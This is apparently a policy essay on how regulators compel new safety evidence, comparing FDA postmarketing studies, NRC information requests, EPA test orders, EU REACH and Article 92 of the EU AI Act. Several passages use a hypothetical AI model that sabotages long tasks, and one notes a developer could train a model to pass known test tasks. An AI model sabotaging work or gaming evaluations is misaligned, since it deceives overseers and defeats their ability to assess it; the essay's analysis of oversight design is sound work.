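Critics of postmarketing requirements argue that a company has little reason to finish the required studies quickly once its drug is on sale. This argument depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

Companies often still need something from the FDA after a drug is approved, because they regularly return for approval of a second or third use of the same drug. Herder argues that this is probably why they comply with postmarketing requirements, since they have little fear of enforcement. But the FDA has less influence over a company with no further applications planned.

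In 2015 the FDA required makers of testosterone products, which doctors prescribe to men with low levels of the hormone, to study whether the products cause heart attacks and strokes. Other companies joined a shared trial, but Perrigo, which sold a testosterone gel, declined to join and did not start its own. *FDA Cites Perrigo for Missing Postmarketing Requirement Deadline* (Mezher, 2018) reports that Perrigo asked the FDA to waive the study as an "undue financial burden" and argued that its gel was equivalent to a generic drug, which section 505(o)(3) does not cover. The FDA rejected both arguments and declared the gel misbranded.

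The other companies went ahead with the trial, known as TRAVERSE. It began enrolling in 2018, about two years after the FDA's deadline for Perrigo's final protocol, and eventually included more than 5,000 men. The results, published in 2023, showed no more heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths with testosterone than with a placebo. In 2025 the FDA told makers to add the results to their labels and remove warning language about those risks. These changes favoured the companies, and a company that expects such a result has a commercial reason to finish its study.

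Strong evidence supports another claim, that the penalties are too weak to change a company's decision. A large heart safety trial can easily cost more than the $10 million maximum fine, and the FDA imposed no such fine in the law's first decade. The sales ban would hurt a company far more, but it would also take the medicine away from patients who may depend on it.

According to Herder, the FDA also has no legal authority to withdraw a drug's approval merely because the company did not fulfil a requirement attached to it, such as completing a study. Accelerated approvals are an exception. For other drugs, the agency needs separate grounds, which the missing study might have supplied.

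*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that FDA experts opposed approving Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, partly because the safety data were limited. The FDA approved it in 2021 anyway and required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused. Liver damage was one of the side effects the study was meant to evaluate.

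In April 2026 the FDA proposed withdrawing Tavneos on the grounds that the application contained untrue statements and that newly revealed information undermined the evidence that the drug works. Amgen, which owns the drug's maker, declined to withdraw it voluntarily, and in July Amgen (2026) asked for summary judgment or a hearing. The FDA did not cite the late study among its grounds, so the delay itself had no apparent effect on Amgen's right to sell the drug.

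Tavneos also fits the claim that some studies become harder once a drug is on sale. Patients who can get a prescription have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. This matters less for AI, because a developer can start testing a released model the same day without recruiting anyone. But developers replace AI models within months, which creates a different timing problem. The FDA releases companies from studies that would no longer provide useful information. Under a similar rule, an AI company could wait until its next model came out and then argue that testing the old one was no longer useful.

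The FDA has some power over drugs on the market even without a study from the company. *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s* (Coffey, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after its own review, the agency required the makers of 12 diabetes and obesity drugs, including Ozempic and Zepbound, to warn about a rare eye disorder. But a review can use only existing evidence. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) reports that companies rarely run further trials of a new drug's original approved use when the FDA attaches no requirement or commitment. An order may therefore be the only way to get new evidence, even if it arrives four years late.

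It is harder to establish whether the 2007 law made patients safer. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs in which the overall time from approval to the first safety action did not change significantly after the law, though some actions came earlier. The law may still have improved the evidence behind those actions, but the review's timing measure would not show that.

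The 2022 change to accelerated approval deals with several of these problems by letting the FDA require a trial to start while the company still needs its approval. Section 505(o)(3) has no equivalent for safety studies. If the FDA wants a safety study to begin before the drug goes on sale, it has to delay or refuse approval.

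## Questions that compel new analysis: nuclear regulators' information requests

The NRC can obtain new safety evidence from a company by asking it questions, both during its review of a reactor application and after the reactor starts running. Companies can answer many of these questions from their files, but others take months of new calculation. A company that fails to answer can have its application denied or put its licence at risk.

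The NRC has two separate powers to request information. During a review, its staff send written questions called requests for additional information (RAIs). Once a company holds a licence, the NRC can require sworn answers under 10 CFR 50.54(f).

### Questions before the licence

Reviewers have to tie each request for additional information (RAI) to a rule. The NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), an instruction for staff who review reactors, lists three parts of a request: the rule the applicant has to meet, the problem with the application, and the information the staff need. Reviewers should draft their safety evaluation first, leaving "holes" where they cannot yet reach a conclusion, and then request the information needed to fill them.

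The instruction includes a model question to a plant owner who had stated that 11 radioactive substances would not be present in the air where workers handle fuel, although the plant's existing safety report allowed for very small amounts of them. The staff cited the rules on radiation exposure, explained that high concentrations could significantly increase workers' doses, and asked for the assumptions behind the owner's statement. The owner could answer quickly if it had a sound calculation on file but would otherwise have to do one, and the staff would not necessarily know which was the case when they sent the question.

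Even when an application is complete, reviewers can also ask for the inputs to a company's calculations so that they can run their own.

Applicants usually have 30 days to reply. They can have up to 60 if two branch chiefs agree, and longer if more senior managers approve. Reviewers should try to ask everything in one round, and they need senior managers' agreement before starting a second. The instruction includes suggested wording for warning applicants in writing, if they might miss the agreed date, that the NRC may deny their application under section 2.108 of its rules.

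The NRC used section 2.108 against Oklo, a California company that applied in March 2020 to build and run a small reactor called Aurora at the Idaho National Laboratory. Both sides knew early that the application had gaps. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* (2022), the agency accepted the application for review in June 2020 under a new two-step procedure meant to let Oklo fill the gaps.

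The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo submitted it. In its announcement, the NRC (2022) listed multiple information requests, audits and public meetings, and blamed Oklo for not providing information on several key topics. The main gaps concerned the accidents that could happen at Aurora and how Oklo had decided which parts of the reactor counted as safety equipment.

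Oklo had replied to the questions, but the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) treats the information as insufficient. An applicant therefore cannot avoid denial under section 2.108 by sending an inadequate answer on time. An RAI is stronger than a request, because a company that wants a licence must either produce whatever analysis the reviewers need to reach a finding or persuade them that it is unnecessary.

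After the denial, Oklo could still submit a complete application later, and the NRC's public notice, *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application* (2022), gave it the opportunity to demand a hearing. Oklo told World Nuclear News that its application was the first the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant, so everyone had a lot to learn. Like a drug company that receives a complete response letter, Oklo could decline to do the missing work, but it could not then build the reactor.

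### Sworn answers after the licence

For licensed plants, 50.54(f) works like the Part 53 rule described earlier. The owner answers under oath, and the NRC uses the answers to decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation*, staff may use the rule when they identify a potential health, safety or environmental problem at one or more plants. They do not have to show first that any plant is unsafe.

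US nuclear regulators must justify the burden of an information request before they issue it, as they must under Part 53 (*Information requests*, Code of Federal Regulations). The exception is when they are checking whether a plant complies with its current licensing basis, which is the set of requirements and commitments on which its licence rests.

The exception seems sensible, since a plant's owner should be able to show at any time that it is complying with its licence. Asking whether the licence demands enough is a greater burden, because the owner may have done everything the NRC ever required and still have no answer.

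### The Fukushima letters

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The wave was much too high for the plant's defences. US regulators wanted to know whether American plants also relied on outdated estimates of the earthquakes and floods they might face.

On 12 March 2012 the NRC sent its *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2012), a letter under 50.54(f), to all companies with power reactor licences and to holders of construction permits. The NRC exempted holders of the newer combined licences from the earthquake and flood questions, which it considered resolved for their plants.

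One part of the letter required engineers to carry out "walkdowns", close physical inspections of each plant's existing protection against earthquakes and floods. The engineers checked whether this protection met current requirements, and the owners had to correct and report anything that had degraded.

The other part required owners to recalculate the earthquake and flood hazards at their sites using the latest NRC requirements and guidance, which could differ a lot from what engineers had used to design the plants decades earlier. In a filing that justified the request, the NRC said each owner had to submit its method, its new estimate of the hazards, and an assessment of what that estimate meant for the plant. An owner that could not comply had to tell the NRC within 90 days, or within 60 for the letter's questions about emergency preparedness.

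The walkdowns look like a check on compliance, which the NRC can demand without justifying the burden. The recalculations went beyond compliance, because a plant could comply fully with a licence that was based on too small a flood. The NRC also had political backing for this work, since Congress had used a spending law for 2012 to call for a re-evaluation of the hazards.

The NRC's *Information Collection Request*, a federal paperwork record, estimates that 525 responses would take 457,502 hours, or about 870 hours each. The work varied widely. Some responses only confirmed that the letter had arrived, while the industry provisionally estimated that a single full study of earthquake risk would take 15,000 to 30,000 hours. The industry also warned that the country did not have enough specialists to study every hazard on the proposed schedule.

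Owners finished the walkdowns by November 2012. NRC inspectors then followed up, and the agency issued an assessment for each plant, according to *Plant Walkdowns of Seismic and Flooding Protection Features* (2017), an NRC page that Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire reposted.

The effect of the recalculations is harder to establish. The NRC issued three orders requiring new safety measures at the same time as the letter, without waiting for the recalculations, and told Congress that plants had to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest (NRC 2012). These measures included extra emergency equipment, so any improvement from that equipment does not show that the information request worked. In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted three to two not to require, in a new rule, that plants protect this equipment against the recalculated hazards. The agency would instead decide plant by plant whether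 to demand more.

The letters gave the NRC evidence that plant owners had not planned to produce, but the NRC still had to decide separately whether to act on it. The commissioners who wanted the stronger rule lost the vote even though the hazard estimates were available by then.

### When a question becomes an order

The request to recalculate the hazards was in effect an order for new analysis. Owners could not answer it with old reports, because the NRC wanted to check the estimates in those reports. The NRC also required owners to use current methods, and it could act against their licences.

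A regulator's question compels new analysis when the company cannot truthfully reply "we don't know" and do nothing more. The AI company in the earlier example could give that reply if a regulator asked only for its existing results on sabotage. It would have to run a test if the regulator instead asked how often the model sabotages tasks lasting more than eight hours, required an estimate based on a current method, and could restrict the model if no estimate arrived.

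A request for additional information (RAI) can also make a new test necessary because of the rule it cites. One NRC rule requires an applicant for a new kind of reactor to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature. If the feature is a valve that nobody has built before, and the applicant has no convincing calculation or experience with similar valves, it may have to test the valve to answer a question about its reliability. The NRC does not have to design the test or order the applicant to run it.

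This way of getting evidence depends on the regulator having something the company needs. An AI regulator that could ask questions but had no power over whether a model stays on sale would be in a much weaker position than the NRC. The AI regulator would also need a clear rule to cite. An NRC reviewer can cite a limit on radiation doses, but there is no equally settled limit on how often a model may sabotage its work.

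### How many questions the NRC asks

In 2016, members of Congress led by Senator James Inhofe asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how many requests for additional information (RAIs) the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had sent in the previous five years (OK Energy Today, *Inhofe Seeks GAO Inquiry on Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Data Collection Program*, 2016). The NRC reviews more than 2,500 applications of all kinds a year, and the GAO reported in 2017 that the total was unknown because NRC offices did not specifically track the number of RAIs they issued.

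The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, did its own count for new reactor designs in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), using public NRC records up to November 2017. The count also includes audits, in which NRC staff examine a company's internal documents, often to decide what to request formally.

| Reactor design | Year of application | Questions | Audits | Status in November 2017 |
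|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1987 | 2,317 | 5 | Certified |
| System 80+ | 1989 | 532 | 10 | Certified |
| AP600 | 1992 | 5,005 | 15 | Certified |
| AP1000, including an amendment | 2002 | 7,022 | 34 | Certified |
| ESBWR | 2005 | 7,345 | 33 | Certified |
| U.S. EPR | 2007 | 8,055 | 50 | Suspended |
| U.S. APWR | 2007 | 9,044 | 41 | Under review |
| APR1400 | 2014 | 2,378 | 29 | Under review |
| NuScale | 2016 | 1,111 | 22 | Under review |

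The number of questions roughly quadrupled between the ABWR and the U.S. APWR, though System 80+ received the fewest of any design. The drop after 2014 coincides with an NRC effort to ask fewer formal questions and rely more on audits. NuScale's figure covers only about the first nine months of a three-and-a-half-year review, so the final total was higher.

That total is hard to find. When someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in November 2025, the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* consisted of a link to a web page. The NRC has published an index that lists the questions one by one. It also showed the status of its RAIs for NuScale's second design, the US460, which it approved in May 2025, on a public dashboard.

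NRC staff also issue RAIs about subjects other than reactor designs. In fiscal year 2020, they issued 293 about the storage of spent nuclear fuel, according to quarterly figures in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Use of Requests for Additional Information* (2021). None of these counts distinguishes a request for a missing page from one that takes a year of engineering to answer.

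### Endless questions or unfinished applications?

The industry's main complaint is that NRC reviewers ask for far more than they need. Applicants pay to prepare their answers and also pay fees for the hours that NRC staff spend on the review. The Nuclear Energy Institute calculates that reviews of two designs certified in 1997 cost $24 million and $32 million in fees, while the U.S. APWR review had cost $95 million by April 2015 and was still incomplete (all in 2017 dollars). NuScale expected to pay $55–65 million, even though its design had about a third as many safety systems as a large reactor.

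The Nuclear Energy Institute complains that regulatory staff sometimes sent a formal question after agreeing on a call that the answer was already in the application. It says other questions cited only a general rule about what applications must contain, so the company had to guess what would satisfy the reviewer. It adds that companies could then wait months to hear whether an answer was good enough.

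NuScale told the NRC that preparing its application and getting it through the review had cost more than half a billion dollars. The expected review fees were little more than a tenth of that. Most of the money went on developing the evidence, which according to Business Wire included an application of more than 12,000 pages and over 2 million pages of supporting information for audits. Some of this work would have been needed to design a reactor anyway, so the NRC's questions account for only part of the total.

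The NRC replies that companies apply before they have finished designing their reactors. Its *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) gives the example of a new valve in NuScale's emergency cooling system, meant to stop other valves from opening at the wrong time. NuScale had not completed the necessary tests when it applied in December 2016. It ran them during the review, and the results led to many design changes, which NuScale and the NRC then had to analyse. NuScale had also not finished the required design of the reactor's piping.

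NuScale was often late as well. The NRC had proposed 30 days for each reply, and NuScale asked for 60 so it could send better answers. It met the 60-day deadline for about 70% of the questions on the main application. Many of the late answers concerned the 29 problems that NuScale and the NRC had listed as most challenging.

The NRC admits that its reviewers sometimes sent questions when it would have been better to look at the company's documents first, and that they did not always know how much their part of the design mattered to overall safety. But the agency rejected NuScale's request for a formal appeal process, arguing that it would take a lot of time and that companies could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

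The NuScale review supports the NRC on the most important questions. The valve tests changed the design, and changes made during the review also addressed a possible accident in which boron, which absorbs neutrons, shifts inside the reactor and allows the nuclear reaction to restart. Saving money by leaving either problem for the first plant's operators to discover would have been a bad outcome.

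The industry has a better case on minor questions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found the use of RAIs for spent fuel effective and efficient overall, but some project managers believed that technical reviewers asked questions out of curiosity. When the auditors asked 25 staff members whether they should send an RAI about a legal requirement that made little difference to safety, 60% said yes, 24% said no, and the rest were unsure. A company could therefore get different questions depending on who reviewed its application.

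The NRC responded with clearer guidance for reactor reviewers. Under this guidance, reviewers should ask about any legal requirement an applicant has not addressed at all, however small the risk. If the applicant has addressed the requirement and the reviewer only wants more detail, a question about a low-risk matter may not be worthwhile. Companies seem less unhappy than their trade association, since those the GAO interviewed were generally satisfied with the process. Their two common criticisms were that staff sometimes departed from guidance and that applicants did not always understand what the NRC expected.

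### Grading the questions

When the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses a new reactor design, it uses three categories to tell the company how serious its questions are. It issues a regulatory query to ask for clarification or further information. It raises a regulatory observation when it sees a potential shortfall that will take new work to resolve, and the company then publishes a plan for that work. It raises a regulatory issue only when a shortfall is serious enough to prevent it from accepting the design.

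Regulatory issues are rare. The ONR raised two during its assessment of Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR reactor design. One concerned the company's estimates of the radioactive material the reactor would produce in normal operation, and the other concerned its analysis of the probability of accidents. Hitachi-GE resolved both, and the ONR accepted the design in December 2017.

A company that receives an observation knows that a paragraph of explanation will probably not be enough, whereas an American applicant may have to infer this from the wording of an RAI. The grades also let outsiders see how many questions called for substantial new work. The NRC's list of 29 challenging problems provided similar information about NuScale, but only for one review.

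### Questions under a deadline

Recent US policy has pushed the NRC to finish its reviews faster. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told it to make licensing more efficient and predictable. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months, depending on the type of application. According to CATF's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, part of the reasoning is the administration's contrast between the 133 reactors the United States authorised for construction between 1954 and 1978 and the record since then.

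*NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update* (Kock and Bowman, 2025) describes how the agency is responding. Its new target times are on average about 47% shorter than the old ones. Staff draft safety evaluations earlier, and for most applications they aim to spend 15% less time than on similar past reviews. The office that handles decommissioning and low-level waste now uses audits more, which has shortened its reviews by several months and reduced requests for additional information.

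NRC offices are also replacing some RAIs with requests for confirmation. For example, a reviewer who has seen a maximum operating temperature in a company's records asks the company to confirm the figure formally, usually with a yes or no. This saves everyone time when the information already exists. A confirmation request cannot produce a new analysis, so it is a good substitute only for RAIs that never needed one. The figures from Kock and Bowman measure time and staff hours, not whether reviewers now miss more problems.

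The executive order also requires the NRC to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it collects. The agency adopted *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (NRC, 2026) in August 2026 to put the caps into practice. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant no longer pays for additional staff hours. This addresses part of the industry's complaint about cost, but it gives the NRC a financial reason to avoid a late question that might require months of new work. Under the order, the NRC can pause a deadline only when the applicant is at fault. A company with a weak safety case might therefore gain from answering slowly, unless the NRC is willing to blame it for the delay or deny its application, as it did Oklo's.

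## Direct orders to test, and how much risk must be shown first: chemicals

The FDA and the NRC can withhold an approval or a licence until a company produces the evidence they want. The EPA cannot do this for a chemical already on the American market, so it depends on its power to require tests. For forty years, the law made it hardest to require tests for the chemicals the agency knew least about.

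### The circular trigger of 1976

GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) describes two findings that could support a testing requirement under Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, as Congress passed it in 1976. One was the finding of possible unreasonable risk described earlier. The other was that companies produce the chemical in substantial quantities and that people or the environment may be heavily exposed to it. With either finding, the EPA also had to show that necessary data were missing and that only testing could provide them. It then had to write a regulation, publish it for comment and be ready to defend it in court.

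The route based on risk is circular because the EPA needs evidence of possible harm to order the tests that would provide it. If nobody has studied whether a solvent damages the liver, the agency has little evidence that it may. The EPA could sometimes argue from a similar molecule, but it was hard to justify a test order for a chemical with no well-studied relatives. Companies also had little reason to fill the gap. A company introducing a new chemical had to submit any test data it had but did not have to produce any, and the GAO found that companies generally did not volunteer to run tests.

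The exposure-based route required no evidence of harm, but the EPA often lacked exposure data too. In *Chemical Regulation*, Senate testimony on behalf of the GAO, Stephenson (2006) reports that officials complained they might need one regulation to collect the data companies already had and another to order new tests. Finalising a testing rule could take two to ten years. In 1994, officials told the GAO that a single rule could cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars.

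The EPA therefore ordered very few tests. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990), the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals after 14 years and had not finished assessing those. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

Chemical industry representatives told the GAO that the EPA's powers were adequate, and they had a point about the standard of proof. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for inferring that anyone was exposed. But the EPA still could not meet that standard for a chemical it had no information about. The slow rulemaking procedure may have hindered the EPA from requiring tests as much as the required findings did.

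In 1998 the EPA began asking companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts. By 2006 the industry had not agreed to provide data on more than 200 of them, and officials told the GAO that compulsory testing was the only practical option in such cases. The GAO recommended that Congress consider letting the EPA require tests once production of a chemical reached a certain volume. The EPA can find out how much of a chemical companies make without knowing whether it is toxic, so it would not have needed toxicity data to order toxicity tests.

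### Testing by order

Congress chose a different solution in the 2016 Lautenberg Act. It kept the old power and added section 4(a)(2), which lets the EPA demand new information it needs for certain tasks, most importantly evaluating the risks of chemicals it has designated as high-priority. The agency must show that the information is necessary, but it doesn't have to show that the chemical may be harmful. It can also issue an order directly, without a rulemaking or warning the company first.

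In return, the EPA must justify each order in a "statement of need". The statement must identify the missing information, describe how the agency used what was already available, and explain why it chose an order over a rule or a negotiated agreement. It must also explain any requirement to test on vertebrate animals. The EPA must order tests in tiers, considering screening tests or existing information before it demands more advanced tests, unless what it already knows justifies going straight to them.

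The EPA's October 2024 order on 6:2 FTAc shows how tiered testing works. The chemical is one of the PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals. Companies must first measure basic properties, such as how the chemical breaks down in water at different acidity levels, and the EPA uses the results to help decide which further tests it needs. The National Law Review reports that companies had 390 days to complete the water test. Tiered testing can spare companies and animals some unnecessary tests, but it can also delay the toxicity results by more than a year.

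The EPA first used the new power in March 2020, for Pigment Violet 29, a colouring used in car paint and plastics. It ordered tests of how well the pigment dissolves and measurements of how much of it workers breathe in. According to JD Supra, the EPA said the new data, some of which the manufacturer had volunteered, led it to change how it assessed exposure and health effects.

The EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows 23 orders covering 15 chemicals since 2016. The agency issued one in 2020, nine in January 2021, eight in March 2022, and five on PFAS between June 2022 and October 2024. The EPA had planned to test representatives of 24 categories of PFAS in the first phase of its programme alone. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports in its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) that there have been no orders since October 2024, and it considers new ones unlikely until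 the EPA has received existing studies that companies must submit by May 2027.

These orders have covered about one or two chemicals a year, whereas the old power covered as many as seven. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the EPA now studies a short list of high-priority chemicals in more depth, but lowering the threshold did not lead to a large increase in testing. The EPA says orders are complex and resource-intensive to prepare, and a court ruling has since made them more so.

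### The quail test: *Vinyl Institute v. EPA*

The case concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals. The EPA designated it high-priority in December 2019 and had until June 2023 to finish the risk evaluation. In March 2022 it ordered seven companies to test whether long-term exposure harms reproduction in earthworms and birds. In the bird test, a laboratory mixes the chemical into the food of northern bobwhite quail.

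The EPA knew from government monitoring that the chemical was present in water and soil that birds might come into contact with. It also had a 1979 study in which researchers injected the chemical into chicken eggs, but it had found no data on long-term exposure in birds. It estimated in an unpublished spreadsheet that the quail test would cost $288,283.

The Vinyl Institute, a trade group that managed the companies' joint response, chose to run both tests but challenged the quail test in court. On 5 July 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down the order. The court's opinion, *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024), covers six issues.

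| Issue | Who won? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| How existing studies led to the demand for a new one | Vinyl Institute | The EPA discussed only the egg study and did not explain why data on mammals could not stand in for data on birds |
| Why the test needed live animals | Vinyl Institute | The EPA stated that no alternative would work but did not explain why |
| Whether the EPA tested in tiers | Vinyl Institute | It could review existing information instead of ordering screening tests, but it did not explain that review adequately |
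| Why it used an order and not a rule | EPA | An order was faster, and the risk evaluation was behind schedule |
| Whether it had to show that birds encounter harmful amounts | EPA | The law does not require this before a test order |
| Whether it considered cost and laboratory capacity | Vinyl Institute | The cost estimate was not public, and the EPA had no record of considering capacity |

The court agreed that the EPA needed the data on birds, but struck down the order mainly because the EPA had not published its reasons. The agency had considered several computer models as alternatives to live quail, and its lawyers could explain in a few lines why the models were unsuitable (for example, one predicted harm to aquatic species and another dealt with cancer in humans). But the EPA disclosed this material only after the Vinyl Institute sued, so the court refused to consider it.

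The ruling on exposure matters most for drafting a trigger. The Vinyl Institute wanted the EPA to show first that birds encounter the chemical at potentially toxic levels. Nobody can show that without knowing what level is toxic, which the quail test was meant to find out. If the court had agreed, the new power would have been circular too. Only two of the three judges joined this part of the opinion. The third, Judge Walker, also did not join the part on choosing an order over a rule.

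A law based on this experience should state that the regulator must show a gap in the evidence but need not show harm. It should also list the reasons the regulator must publish with the order. This would have added little work for the EPA, which had already done most of the analysis.

The law should also say how closely courts will review an order and what happens to the test during that review. When Congress lowered the threshold in 2016, it kept wording from the 1976 Act that the court reads as requiring closer review than most agency decisions receive. The court cancelled the whole order, including the earthworm test that nobody had challenged, more than two years after the Vinyl Institute sued. An AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. A law could instead let the regulator correct a poor explanation of its order while the test goes ahead.

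The EPA's list shows no replacement for the cancelled order. Under a court-approved agreement, the agency must now finish evaluating the chemical by 31 December 2026. Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026) reports that a court has paused the first known lawsuit over a test order since the ruling. The firm's affiliate, which manages groups of companies that have received test orders, argues that the other seven orders from March 2022 have similar defects. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the EPA wrote all eight orders before it knew what the court would require.

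### Europe's standard list

In the European Union, companies must provide a standard set of data on their chemicals even if no one suspects a problem. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The required data increase with the tonnage, which is roughly the kind of trigger the GAO wanted for the United States. Chemical Processing's *TSA Chemical Review* notes that some of the tests the EPA ordered in 2021, on invertebrates living in soil and sediment, are commonly required in Europe for higher-tonnage substances.

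ECHA uses compliance checks to find missing or inadequate data. The REACH article *Compliance check of registrations* lets ECHA examine any registration, even if it does not suspect a risk. In 2019, the EU raised the minimum share of registrations ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 23% of all registrations, and 34% of those for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, according to the National Law Review.

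ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 190 compliance checks concluded that year and 208 final decisions, some from checks begun earlier. ECHA also issued 208 decisions requesting data in 2024. These figures do not show how often registrations in general are deficient, because ECHA chooses to check those that are likely to have gaps.

About 70% of companies provided the requested information in the cases ECHA followed up in 2024, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Annual Evaluation Report*. ECHA referred the rest to national authorities, which are responsible for enforcement.

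REACH also has a procedure called substance evaluation, for concerns that the standard data cannot resolve. A national authority examines a substance and may demand information beyond the standard list. According to reachonline.eu's *Requests for further information and check of information submitted*, the authority must first draft a decision that gives reasons and sets a deadline. The Irish regulator HSA notes that the authority can prepare further demands if the answers do not settle the concern.

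European regulators issued only 12 substance evaluation decisions in 2025 and three in 2024, so they make demands tailored to a particular concern about as rarely as the EPA issues test orders. The two systems differ mostly because ECHA has a standard list of studies and can demand a missing one without first arguing that it is needed. This works because chemists broadly agree on which properties to measure. AI researchers have no equally settled list, and the first version of one might not include a test for sabotage during nine-hour tasks. An AI regulator would probably need both a standard list and a way to demand tests that aren't on it.

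### Limits that do not depend on proof of harm

Suppose an AI regulator could order a sabotage test only after showing that a model may sabotage its work. The regulator would probably have too little evidence to order a test from a company that had never looked for sabotage, but might well have enough to order one from a company that had looked and honestly reported a few worrying results. A high evidence threshold therefore defeats the purpose of a power meant to fill gaps in the evidence.

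If the regulator only has to point to an important unanswered question, it can always find another test to order, so the law has to limit the power in other ways. The duties to give reasons, consider costs and start with simpler tests limit it without requiring evidence of harm. The EPA also lets companies respond to an order with existing studies, and has accepted them in place of three tests on two flame retardants.

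Regulators also need to check that a test can be done. The EPA's January 2021 orders required companies to measure workers' skin exposure by wiping their hands. Bergeson & Campbell's affiliate says that nobody had validated the protocol for this purpose, and that some of the equipment was incompatible with the chemicals or not commercially available. In another case, the affiliate persuaded the EPA to allow a trial run of a sediment test, which it says confirmed its doubts that the test was feasible. An AI regulator could avoid some of these mistakes by showing the developer a draft protocol while keeping the final decision.

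But showing a developer the protocol carries a risthat the EPA does not face with toxicity tests, because the developer could train its model to behave well on the tasks it has seen. The regulator could publish its reasons for a sabotage test and let the developer comment on the method and a few sample tasks, but keep the real test tasks secret.

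## What Article 92 lets the AI Office do

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can run tests itself or appoint experts to run them, so it can keep the test tasks secret from the developer. (The Act defines "AI Office" as the Commission, so it makes no legal difference which one an article mentions.) It is less clear whether the Commission can also make the developer run a test.

### Two routes to an evaluation

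Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also investigate systemic risks to the EU by evaluating a model with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale to the products built on those models.

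In practice, the compliance route begins with an information request. Suppose the AI Office asks the company in the earlier example for its results on sabotage, and the company replies that it has none. The company could argue that this complete answer leaves no grounds to go further, but the AI Office seems to have the better argument, because the test in the article is whether the information is enough to assess compliance, and an honest and complete answer can still be too little. This route is of little use for older models at the moment. Developers of models marketed before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note.

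The systemic risk route has no such first step. The AI Office may use it "in particular following a qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" mean that an alert is the leading example of a reason to investigate, but not a condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 162*, a copy of another passage from the Act's preamble, supports this reading because it allows for the AI Office investigating possible infringements on its own initiative.

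An alert is still useful because it gives the AI Office a reasoned case from outside experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic risk category. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel has gathered itself. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of members must vote for the alert, which means 31 of the current 60. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on the panel's behalf.

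Neither route requires the AI Office to show first that the model is dangerous, so Article 92 avoids the circular requirement that held back the EPA. Before an evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's agreement.

### Asking for access, and what follows a refusal

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not sufficient. Article 92 also provides for a structured dialogue, in which the AI Office can ask about the developer's internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to the model. This would be a natural time to review the developer's evaluation plan and notice that it contains nothing on sabotage.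 The dialogue is optional, so a developer cannot insist on one to gain time.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued in its comments on the draft implementing regulation that access to a model should be a last resort. This is roughly true when the AI Office is assessing compliance, because it must first find its information insufficient. Article 92 does not set that condition for investigating systemic risks. MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* reports that several AI Office officials and independent experts want evaluations to provide meaningful information about risk without burdening developers excessively.

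A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The EPA has to explain much more in its statements of need. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to describe the existing evidence, compare possible methods or estimate the cost. This makes a request quicker to write, but a court would have less to review if the developer challenged it.

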